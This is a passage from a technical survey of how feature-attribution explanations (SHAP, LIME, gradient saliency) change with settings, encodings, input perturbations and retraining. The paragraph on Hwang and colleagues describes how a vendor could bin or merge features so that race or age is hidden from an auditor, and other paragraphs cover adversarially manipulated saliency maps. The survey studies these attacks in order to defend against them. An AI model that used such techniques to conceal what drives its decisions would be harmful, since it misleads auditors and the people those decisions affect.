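In this example, a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the input (1, 1), independent filling gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Under conditional filling, conditioning on $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.8. If $x_2$ comes first, it therefore gets 0.8 and $x_1$ gets 0.2. If $x_1$ comes first, it gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a score of 0.6 and the unused $x_2$ a score of 0.4.

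*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional version also gave credit to body mass index, which was not in the model, and lowered the scores of the other features.

Supporters of independent filling argue that an explanation of a model should credit only the features the model uses, because an applicant gains nothing by improving an unused one. Sarpong and Commey cite a further argument by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by score and set up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted risk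 fell much more with the independent version. This result is close to true by definition, though, because in a model that is linear in the log odds, setting a feature to its mean removes exactly $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$ from the log odds, which is the feature's independent score.

One argument for conditional filling is that independent filling can make SHAP query the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. No training data constrain the model's output for such inputs, so a score can depend on behaviour that no real applicant will encounter. Aas, Jullum and Løland made this argument for risk management and, according to Sarpong and Commey, warned that highly correlated features could get implausibly large scores. Conditional filling can also expose proxies. If a lender removes race from a model but keeps features that correlate with it, independent filling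 gives race a score of zero, while conditional filling can give it a nonzero score. Chen and colleagues note this use but add that a plain correlation analysis can also find proxies.

The conditional version also did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They first fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than independent scores did. Independent scores improved when they replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

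Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between independent and conditional filling depends on the application, and that independent filling suits most attempts to explain a model. That is convincing for a refusal letter, since the applicant wants to know what this model did. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both. Independent filling runs the model on inputs outside its data, and conditional filling requires a second model of how the features depend on one another. The choice of second model is another setting that can change the scores. Chen and colleagues assumed normal distributions, while other researchers have used copulas or neural networks.

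### A shift that the network cancels

Pixel values are a convention. Software can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, used this to build two networks that compute the same function. They trained one on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with pixels from 0 to 1. The second received the same images with a constant $m=-1$ added to every pixel. In its first layer, they replaced each neuron's bias $b$ with $b-w\cdot m$, so that

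$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, and the outputs and derivatives are identical for every image.

Plain gradient maps were also identical under the two encodings, but maps from gradient times input differed because this method multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. It gives every black pixel a score of zero in the first encoding and every white pixel a score of zero in the second, and in MNIST the white pixels form the digit. Integrated gradients changed when the baseline was all zeros but not when it was the darkest value in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then used a faint drawing of a cat as the constant and again let the biases cancel it. The map for a digit then showed a cat under gradient times input and under integrated gradients with either baseline.

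The result for integrated gradients is less damaging than it looks. A baseline of zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the two maps compare the digit with different images. An analyst who added the same constant to the baseline as to the images would have obtained identical maps, whether or not the constant contained the cat, because $x-x'$ and the derivatives along the path would have matched. The main danger is that someone changes the encoding and leaves the baseline at zero. Gradient times input has no baseline, so it can't be corrected this way. Kindermans and colleagues point out that normalising the data would undo these particular shifts, but not every transformation.

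### Settings of image explainers

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, examined seven explainers on 1,735 photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. One explainer, Sliding Patch, covers one square of the image at a time and records how much the class probability changes. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps because they hid too little of the ball to change the probability much. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. Each map correctly shows the effect of hiding a patch of that size, but locating the ball requires a patch size that fits it.

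An explainer's settings can affect its results more than the random seed does. Bansal and colleagues scored maps with an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image, highest-scored first, and measures how quickly the class probability rises. In LIME, changing the number of patches the image is split into made the average test score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed. This ratio overstates the difference for a single image, because averaging over 1,735 images shrinks independent seed noise about 42-fold but does not shrink a shift common to all images. The maps for individual images did change with the seed.

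Gradient-based maps were more stable for robust classifiers, which are trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to the image. Sliding Patch and LIME showed no consistent improvement. But the robust version of the ResNet-50 network classified only 56% of test images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary version.

Steadier maps can also hide real differences between models. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. As Bansal and colleagues raised the number of copies, the ordinary network's maps became more similar to the robust network's plain gradient maps, even though the two networks are different classifiers. The SSIM between the maps rose by a factor of up to about 1.4.

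### Binning and encoding

The way an analyst encodes a feature can also change its SHAP ranking. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped age into bins in several ways and retrained a boosted-tree model on census income data each time. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's feature rankings. Where it had been the most important feature, it frequently dropped by three to five places. Retraining makes these changes hard to interpret, because a model that sees only coarse age groups may actually rely less on age.

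Hwang and colleagues also describe an attack in which a vendor hides the role of age or race from an auditor. On data about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. The scores still added up to the original predicted outcome in 98% of cases. When the age boundaries were tuned to push age down the ranking, the figure ranged from 89% to 97%, so an auditor who checked the sums would have had some warning. The paper is inconsistent about the model, which is fixed in the description of the set-up but trained on the transformed feature in the formal definition.

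In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a random forest that predicted high incomes from 12 features fixed, and verified that its trees had not changed. Patel gave the forest the midpoint of each person's age bin instead of their exact age. For KernelSHAP, this is equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with the rounded age, against a background of people with rounded ages.

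Hwang and colleagues give a small example of the consequence. Four loan applicants are 30, 40, 40 and 50 years old, and the youngest, Ann, is refused. In a linear model, her age score is $\beta(30-40)=-10\beta$. If everyone under 50 goes into one bin and each bin is represented by its median, Ann's age becomes 40, the average becomes 42.5, and her score under the same model shrinks to $-2.5\beta$.

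Patel explained 120 test cases under six binnings and compared how much binning changed the age score with how much rerunning the explainer on unbinned data changed it. The ratio of the first change to the second is above 1 when binning changed the score more than a rerun did.

| Binning of age | KernelSHAP ratio | LIME ratio | Predicted classes that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bins of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
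| 5 bins of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10 bins of equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 3 bins of equal size | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 5 bins of equal size | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% |
| 10 bins of equal size | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Binning the features changed KernelSHAP's scores by more than the variation between reruns in all six conditions, and LIME's in two. LIME's count falls to one if the scores are expressed as shares of the total. The lower count doesn't show that LIME is more dependable, because its scores varied about seven times as much between reruns as KernelSHAP's, so a change had to be larger to exceed that variation. Patel doesn't claim that binning had no effect on LIME. LIME also bins continuous features into quartiles by default, which Patel had to switch off.

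The KernelSHAP ratios also call for caution, because Patel describes redrawing the feature subsets between runs but not the 40 background rows. The choice of rows was a major source of noise in the rerun experiments. Redrawing the rows too would probably have lowered the ratios, and the smallest might have fallen below 1. The changes were also modest in absolute terms. The largest median change was about 2 percentage points of predicted probability, and the median case kept the same top three features in every condition. The 20-place moves that Hwang and colleagues found were extreme cases in a ranking where each category had its own column.

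In between 45% and 94% of cases, KernelSHAP scores changed by more than nearly all rerun noise while the predicted class stayed the same. The predicted probability can change even when the class does not, and larger changes in probability tended to go with larger changes in the age score. In a separate experiment with 60 cases, Patel retrained the forest on binned ages. With five bins, the scores moved about twice as far as they did with the fixed model.

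### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six explainers on tabular data, news text and photographs, using enough samples for the scores to stabilize. On COMPAS, which has seven features, KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 feature subsets. Sampling noise is therefore not the main cause of these disagreements.

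For a neural network on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the first two methods disagreed with the last two. The lender's risk score from the start of this section, $2m-0.1w$, suggests why.

| Explainer | Missed payments | Income |
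|---|---|---|
| Gradient or SmoothGrad | 2 | −0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 6 | −4 |
| SHAP, all past applicants | 2 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, approved applicants | 4 | 5 |

All these numbers are exact. The gradient measures the effect of one more unit. Gradient times input and integrated gradients compare the applicant with someone who has no missed payments and no income, so an income of 40,000 counts as lowering the risk. SHAP compares the applicant with people who earn more, so the same income counts as raising it. A data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about a similar case, in which two explainers gave bankruptcy opposite signs for the same loan refusal.

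Two explainers contradict each other only if they estimate the same quantity and differ by more than their noise. KernelSHAP and an exact tree algorithm should match if they use the same background, the same rule for absent features and the same output scale. If they then differ by more than their noise, at least one is wrong. LIME and SHAP usually estimate different quantities, though these can be close. On photographs, where both scored the same patches, their average rank correlation was 0.90. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001.

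The fact that explanations have different targets does not justify giving an applicant whichever list is at hand. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here because an explanation that always matches expectations cannot reveal that a model works in an unexpected way. Of 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, half had a personal rule of thumb and five had no way to resolve them.

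*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that explainers agree more. This changes the model but does not settle which question its users need answered. A more direct remedy is to state the comparison along with the score. Whether "income was the main reason" is true depends on the explainer's settings, but anyone with access to the model can check the claim "your income raised your risk compared with approved applicants."

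## Small changes to the input

Input sensitivity is how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. For example, a lender's list of reasons can change when an applicant rounds their income, even if the lender fixes the explainer's settings and states what the application is compared with. A little camera noise can also change the saliency map of a photograph. Input sensitivity affects exact explainers as well as those that sample, so more computation does not remove it.

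### Worst cases and averages

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure input sensitivity with the local Lipschitz constant:

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

For categorical data such as COMPAS, where tiny changes mean little, they take the maximum over real cases in the test set close to $x$. They don't say what value of the ratio is acceptable in general, and use it only to compare explainers.

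Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|$$

Over the same radius $r$, max-sensitivity is at most $r$ times the Lipschitz constant. Neither formula requires the prediction to stay the same, so an analyst has to check that separately.

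Both measures describe the worst case, which an average can hide. *MESD* (2026), for example, perturbs the input at random $K$ times and averages $1/(1+D)$ over the copies, where $D$ is the Euclidean distance between the old and new scores. If 99 copies leave the scores unchanged and one moves them by a distance of 1, the average is 0.995, close to the maximum of 1, but the max-sensitivity is at least 1. The average better reflects the effect of rounding errors and sensor noise, but the worst case matters if someone might choose the input deliberately.

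The search for the worst case can miss it, which makes the estimate of instability too low. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input for most explainers but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Noise in the explainer can make the estimate too high. If two LIME runs on the same input differ by 0.02, two inputs that are 0.001 apart will show a ratio of explanation change to input change of about 20, even if the quantity LIME is estimating has not changed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that explainers which query the model on altered inputs were less stable than gradient-based ones, but they do not describe holding LIME's random draws fixed, so noise may account for part of the difference. Noise can't explain all of the instability, because occlusion, which hides parts of the image and makes no random draws, also gave very different maps for noisy copies of a handwritten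 digit.

### Equal outputs and different gradients

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$, and a single unit is enough to show the problem. The function $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)$ is flat up to 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. Between $x=0.999$ and $x=1.001$, the output rises only from 0 to 0.001, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1. This change in the gradient is 500 times the distance between the points. Points closer to the kink give even larger ratios, so the gradient's Lipschitz constant is unbounded, while its max-sensitivity is 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly for this reason.

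Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives scores of 0 and 0.001 at these two points, because its scores must add up to the change in output from the baseline. This rule prevents a jump when there is one feature, but not when there are two. The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ from the earlier examples, which a network can compute as $x_1-\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, returns 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1).

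| Explainer | Scores at (1, 1.01) | Scores at (1.01, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| SHAP, background (0, 0) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

SHAP stays the same here because it combines the model's outputs, not its slopes. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) uses this to bound how much SHAP scores can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two nearby inputs, including the inputs SHAP creates by filling in features. Exact SHAP scores for $d$ features then change by at most $2\sqrt{d}\,L$ times that distance. In the example, $L=1$ and the points are 0.014 apart, so the scores could have changed by at most 0.04. The bound gives no useful limit for tree models, because their outputs jump between nearby inputs.

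*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) gives a general explanation of why gradients change so abruptly. All the inputs that produce a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the inputs with an output of 1 form an L-shaped line with its corner at (1, 1). The two points in the table lie on different arms, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them. If the corner were rounded into an arc with a radius of 0.01, the gradient would still turn by 90 degrees over a path of 0.016 along the arc.

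Their bound applies to networks that use softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$$

If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

$$\|n(x')-n(x)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_S(x,x')\le\beta C\,d_S(x,x')$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby, $d_S$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. On a strongly curved surface, two almost identical images can be far apart along it, so the gradient can turn further. A larger $\beta$ makes the kink sharper, and ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, for which the bound gives no limit.

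One remedy, based on the formula, is to compute the explanation on a copy of the network with softplus units and a small $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues found that values around 1 work well. In the one-unit example, the slopes at 0.999 and 1.001 become 0.49975 and 0.50025, so the jump disappears. But the copy outputs 0.69 at the kink, where the original outputs 0, so the steadier map describes a somewhat different function. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, has a similar effect, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a Lipschitz bound for it that tightens as the noise grows.

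### How much image explanations change

The best-known early evidence comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They compared saliency maps for 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs before and after small changes to the images that preserved the predicted class and barely affected the network's confidence. They produced the maps with plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network's layers.

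When random noise moved every pixel up or down by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the top 1,000 pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average for all three explainers. Two random sets would overlap by about 2%. The maps kept their general shape, so much of the lost overlap probably came from pixels changing rank within the same regions. Changes chosen to disturb the map had a much larger effect. In one case, the highlighted area moved from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the most stable method, and the small images of CIFAR-10 were less affected than the photographs.

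The number of pixels helps explain why chosen changes alter explanations more than random ones do, and why explanations of small images are relatively stable. For a small change $\delta$, the gradient moves by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with the function $g(w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is nonlinear. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and is spread evenly over $d$ inputs. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight changes $w\cdot x$ by $\epsilon\sqrt d$, while moving each in a random direction changes it by only about $\epsilon$. For a 224 by 224 image, which has 150,528 colour values, the first change is about 388 times the second.

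This function is only a partial explanation, because its gradient is always a multiple of $w$, so a change in the input scales all the scores by the same factor and leaves their ranking intact. Rankings change only when a network combines several such functions with different weights. The attribution can then also be most sensitive to changes in a different direction from the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues tested 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the direction that changed the attribution fastest was often nearly perpendicular to the one that changed the prediction score fastest.

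Explanations can change greatly even when the prediction barely does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola show two nearly identical photographs of a dog. A network assigned both the same breed, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient maps look entirely different. Dombrowski and colleagues altered 100 photographs for each of six explanation methods so that the map would match that of an unrelated image. For example, a photograph of a dog received a map in the shape of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's outputs was only about 0.001.

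Tests that use deliberately chosen changes give little information about ordinary use. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*) applied rotation, a sideways shift, brighter lighting, noise and image compression to about 70,000 images. They compared attribution maps only when the predicted class stayed the same. The table shows their average rank correlations for ImageNet, converted to the usual scale from one where 0.5 means no correlation. GradientSHAP is a sampling-based relative of integrated gradients.

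| Explainer | SSIM | Spearman correlation | Top-100 Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

For every explainer except Grad-CAM, the rankings before and after the change were only weakly correlated on the usual scale. Grad-CAM did better partly because its maps have low resolution. For most of the networks, its map was a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels, which was too coarse to show fine changes.

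These averages have two problems. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared the maps pixel by pixel without realigning them. A rotation of 15 degrees moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, so even a map that followed the object perfectly would have scored badly. The reported shares of usable pairs also conflict. On average, 63.3% of ImageNet pairs reportedly kept their class, but the highest rates given for the five perturbations average only 41%. Excluding pairs whose prediction changed is still right, because an attribution should change when the decision does.

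### Realistic neighbours in tabular data

Adding random noise to a loan application makes little sense because many small changes describe applicants who could not exist. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, therefore compare each case with plausible neighbours. They run DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, with several random seeds and keep the $K$ nearest results. They then measure how much each feature's SHAP score differs between the case and these neighbours, using the same background data for both. They apply the method to logistic regression, a neural network and several tree-based models on four datasets from fairness research, and compare how stable the explanations are for different groups of people.

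A counterfactual normally changes the decision, so this design does not isolate input sensitivity. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), for instance, uses DiCE to find a case with the opposite predicted class. When the output changes, the sum of the SHAP scores also changes, so at least some of the scores must change.

The word "fragile" can be misleading here, as the lender's risk score from the previous section, $2m-0.1w$, shows. With all past applicants as the background, SHAP gave the applicant with three missed payments a value of 2 for that feature. It would give a neighbour with one missed payment and the same income a value of −2. The shift of −4 equals the drop in risk, and both explanations are correct. The same holds for logistic regression when SHAP explains the log odds, as it does in the study by Käsbohrer and colleagues. Their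 comparison can show that explanations change more for one group than for another, but this may be because the group's neighbours are further away or because the model responds more strongly to their features. They report distances to the neighbours and to the decision boundary, which help to separate these causes.

### Whether similar inputs should get similar explanations

Most of this research assumes that similar inputs with the same prediction should get similar explanations. This requires inputs that look alike to a person to be alike for the model too. Two images with thousands of pixels may look the same but differ for the model, because invisible changes add up. In a loan application, an extra 100 of income is trivial for most people but can decide the outcome for someone just below an eligibility limit.

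It also requires the model to have the same reasons whenever it gives the same prediction. The function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ returns 1 at both points in the earlier table, but a small increase in $x_1$ raises the output only at (1, 1.01), and a small increase in $x_2$ raises it only at (1.01, 1). The gradient therefore has to differ between the two points to be correct at both.

A stable explanation can mislead people when the model has a threshold. Suppose a lender sets the risk equal to a debt score for applicants who earn less than 30,000, and equal to the number of unpaid bills for everyone else. Two applicants each have a debt score of 3 and three unpaid bills, so both have a risk of 3, but one earns 29,900 and the other 30,100. The first can lower the risk by reducing debt, but the second can lower it only by paying bills. An explanation that attributed half the risk to each feature for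 both applicants would be stable, but it would wrongly suggest to each applicant that either step would help.

SHAP is also unstable here. Against a background applicant who earns 50,000 and has no debt or unpaid bills, it assigns 1.5 each to debt and unpaid bills for the first applicant, but 0 to debt and 3 to unpaid bills for the second. The bound on SHAP does not apply because the lender's rule can jump at 30,000.

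Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of two inputs, and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. The calculation is correct, but knowing the network's sensitivity at one exact input may be of little use to someone who wants to know how the model treats similar cases.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation meant to help someone understand a model and the phenomenon it predicts should include only what the model uses consistently for nearby inputs. Such an explanation may need to be more stable than the model. They accept that an engineer who is debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise.

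This disagreement is largely about which quantity to compute. Sarpong and Commey describe the tension as between fidelity at a single point and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood. An analyst can choose either, provided they state which one they used. Near the lender's threshold, the most useful neighbourhood explanation would be a written statement that different rules apply above and below 30,000, which no single list of scores can convey.

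Low sensitivity is weak evidence that an explanation is good, even when the explainer doesn't return the same list for every input. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three explainers on logistic regression and naive Bayes, simple models for which researchers can derive correct explanations directly. LIME was the least stable of the three but the most accurate.

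### Training networks for steadier gradients

If the network is the source of the fragility, its developers can try to train a smoother one. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, add a penalty to the training loss $\mathcal L$:

$$\mathcal L+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|^2$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input. On ImageNet, networks that were harder to fool had gradient maps that looked more like the input images. This makes the maps easier to read, but a map can resemble the image without being faithful to the model. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating resemblance with interpretability.

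Small gradients are not necessarily stable either. The function $0.01\min(x_1,x_2)$ changes a hundred times more slowly than $\min(x_1,x_2)$, but its gradient still switches entirely from one feature to the other where $x_1=x_2$. To prevent this, training has to limit how fast the gradient changes direction as the input changes.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, try to do this without computing second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation. Their method, ATEX, computes a smoothed gradient of a trained network for each training image, then fine-tunes the network so that its output stays the same when the image moves perpendicular to that gradient. If the output is constant in every perpendicular direction, the new gradient must be parallel to the old one. Close to each image, the network then behaves like $g(w\cdot x)$, whose gradient can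 change in size but not in the ranking of its entries.

Tang and colleagues compared ATEX with softplus smoothing on two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The table shows how well explanations withstood changes designed to suppress their 50 most important pixels. Each pair lists ATEX first and smoothing alone second.

| Dataset | Size of change | Rank correlation | Top-k overlap | Accuracy with ATEX |
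|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 88.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.54 | 0.70 / 0.48 | 87.0% |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.81 / 0.68 | 98.8% |

ATEX helped most when the changes were large, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. But even with ATEX, about 30% of the top pixels on Fashion-MNIST were no longer in the top set after the largest change. The test also favoured ATEX, because Tang and colleagues used the same range of perturbations in training and testing, and the networks had only two convolutional layers. In one of the MNIST tests, with small changes designed to highlight a chosen region, smoothing alone did slightly better on top-k overlap.

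A more common approach is adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail. Yeh and colleagues report that it made gradient explanations less sensitive and more faithful. Training a network to produce certain explanations also seems to make it more robust. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) trained networks to match the gradient maps of a robust network, and the new networks became harder to fool. They do not recommend this as a defence because it requires a robust network to begin with. On photographs, making a network robust can reduce accuracy much more than ATEX did, as it did for the robust ResNet-50 that Bansal and colleagues examined.

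All of these methods produce a new model. A lender who adopts such a model must validate its predictions again, and the steadier explanations apply only to the new model's decisions. They cannot help an auditor who has to explain the old model's past refusals.

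## Retraining the model on the same data

Running the same training program again on the same data can produce a new model. The explanation for a refusal may then change even if the refusal stands.

Suppose a lender buys each applicant's debt score from two credit agencies, and the two scores, $a$ and $b$, always match. In the lender's records, risk rises by 2 for every point of debt score. The models $2a$, $2b$ and $a+b$ all fit these records perfectly. The table shows each model's attributions for an applicant with $a=b=1$, measured against a background of zeros.

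| Model | Predicted risk | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Prediction if $a=1$ and $b=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2a$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $2b$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $a+b$ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP with independent filling all give these scores without any noise. The models' predictions differ only for applicants on whom the agencies disagree, and the records contain none. This is an extreme case of model multiplicity, since the three models are equally accurate on the records but compute their predictions differently.

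SHAP with conditional filling gives 1 and 1 for all three models, because either debt score reveals the other. This removes the disagreement, but only because SHAP assigns half the credit in $2a$ and $2b$ to a feature the model doesn't use. When the features are imperfectly correlated, some disagreement remains. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, a model that returned $x_1$ had conditional scores of 0.6 and 0.4. A model that returned $x_2$ would have scores of 0.4 and 0.6, so the ranking of the features still reverses.

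### How training settles on one model

In a neural network, the random initial weights can determine which of two equal features appears as the main reason in an explanation. The simplest case is a model $w_a a + w_b b$ trained by gradient descent. Since $a$ and $b$ are equal, every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 1.2 and 0.8, which add up to the required 2. If another seed starts them at −0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.8 and 1.2, and the other agency's score, $b$, becomes the main reason.

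A penalty on the squared weights removes this freedom. The sum of squares is 4 for $2a$ and for $2b$ but only 2 for $a+b$, so training favours $a+b$ whatever the starting point.

With boosted trees, by contrast, the software builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and chooses the feature for each split that reduces the error most. If two features are identical, they tie, and the software uses a tie-breaking rule to choose one. If the rule is to take the first column, the software would choose $a$ under every seed, so the explanation would depend on the order of the columns.

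Many developers also train each tree on a random sample of the rows or columns. Column sampling leaves $a$ out of some trees, which then have to use $b$. When two features are similar but not identical, row sampling may change which one gives the better split. Once a tree has used $a$, the remaining errors contain less of the information that $a$ and $b$ share, so later trees gain less from using $b$.

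Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, measured how retraining changes feature rankings in XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Without row or column sampling, 50 seeds produced identical rankings. They then trained 50 models on the same breast cancer data, with each tree fitted to a random 80% of the rows, and ranked the 30 features by average absolute SHAP score. In 102 of the 435 pairs of features, the flip rate (how often the two features swap order between models) exceeded 10%.

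They also trained 20 small neural networks on the breast cancer data and found flip rates above 10% in 380 of the 435 pairs. When they instead kept one network and reran KernelSHAP with different background rows, only 47 pairs exceeded 10%, so explainer noise accounts for little of the result. But their usual procedure also changed the train-test split with every seed, which probably contributed to the 380. For XGBoost, keeping the test set fixed reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

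### Separate groups or gradual change

In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2025) tested whether retraining leads to a few distinct explanations. If so, an analyst could describe each one and state how often it occurs. For each split of the data, Bensmail trained 1,000 models, averaged each model's absolute SHAP scores over the test cases, and grouped the resulting lists with k-means, a clustering algorithm. Logistic regression produced two or three groups in each of ten splits of the breast cancer data, and two in each of ten splits of COMPAS. Accuracy hardly differed between groups. In one breast cancer split, it was 97.1% in one group and 96.3% in the other.

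Models with similar accuracy could still make very different predictions for the same person. In the same split, a typical model from one group gave a patient with a benign tumour a 15% probability of cancer, while a typical model from the other gave 99.9%.

Bensmail also varied the regularisation strength, the size of the penalty on the weights, by a factor of 10,000 across these runs, so they were not plain repetitions. When the strength was held fixed, all 1,000 runs gave essentially the same explanation in every split. This is expected, because logistic regression with a squared penalty has a single best solution and the software found it without random steps. For logistic regression, this control shows that variation in settings explains the groups, although Bensmail writes in the abstract that it does not. The random forests in the study also had varying settings.

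The groups may not have been separate either. In the split with the benign tumour, Bensmail's parameter $C$ ran from 0.01 to 1.67 in one group and from 1.68 to 100 in the other, with larger values meaning a weaker penalty. The clustering could produce only two to eight groups, so it would have divided even a smooth progression into at least two.

In an October 2026 revision, Bensmail describes the change as gradual. The new experiment used 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, fitted with 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits. Most of the change in LIME's explanations was spread over a thousandfold range of the penalty parameter $C$, and most of the change in SHAP's over a 200-fold range. Accuracy averaged 98.4% and differed by only 0.2 percentage points between models with strong and weak penalties, but the top-50 gene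 lists from the two ends of the range shared only about 34 genes.

The revision also includes two experiments that varied only the seed, with 100 runs on each split.

| Model | What varied | Explanations under LIME | Explanations under SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Penalty strength | Gradual change | Gradual change |
| Deep neural network | Seed | One group in all 100 splits | In 79 splits, a second group of 2 to 7 runs, mostly with reversed signs |
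| Boosted trees with row and column sampling | Seed | One group in all 100 splits | One group in 99 splits |

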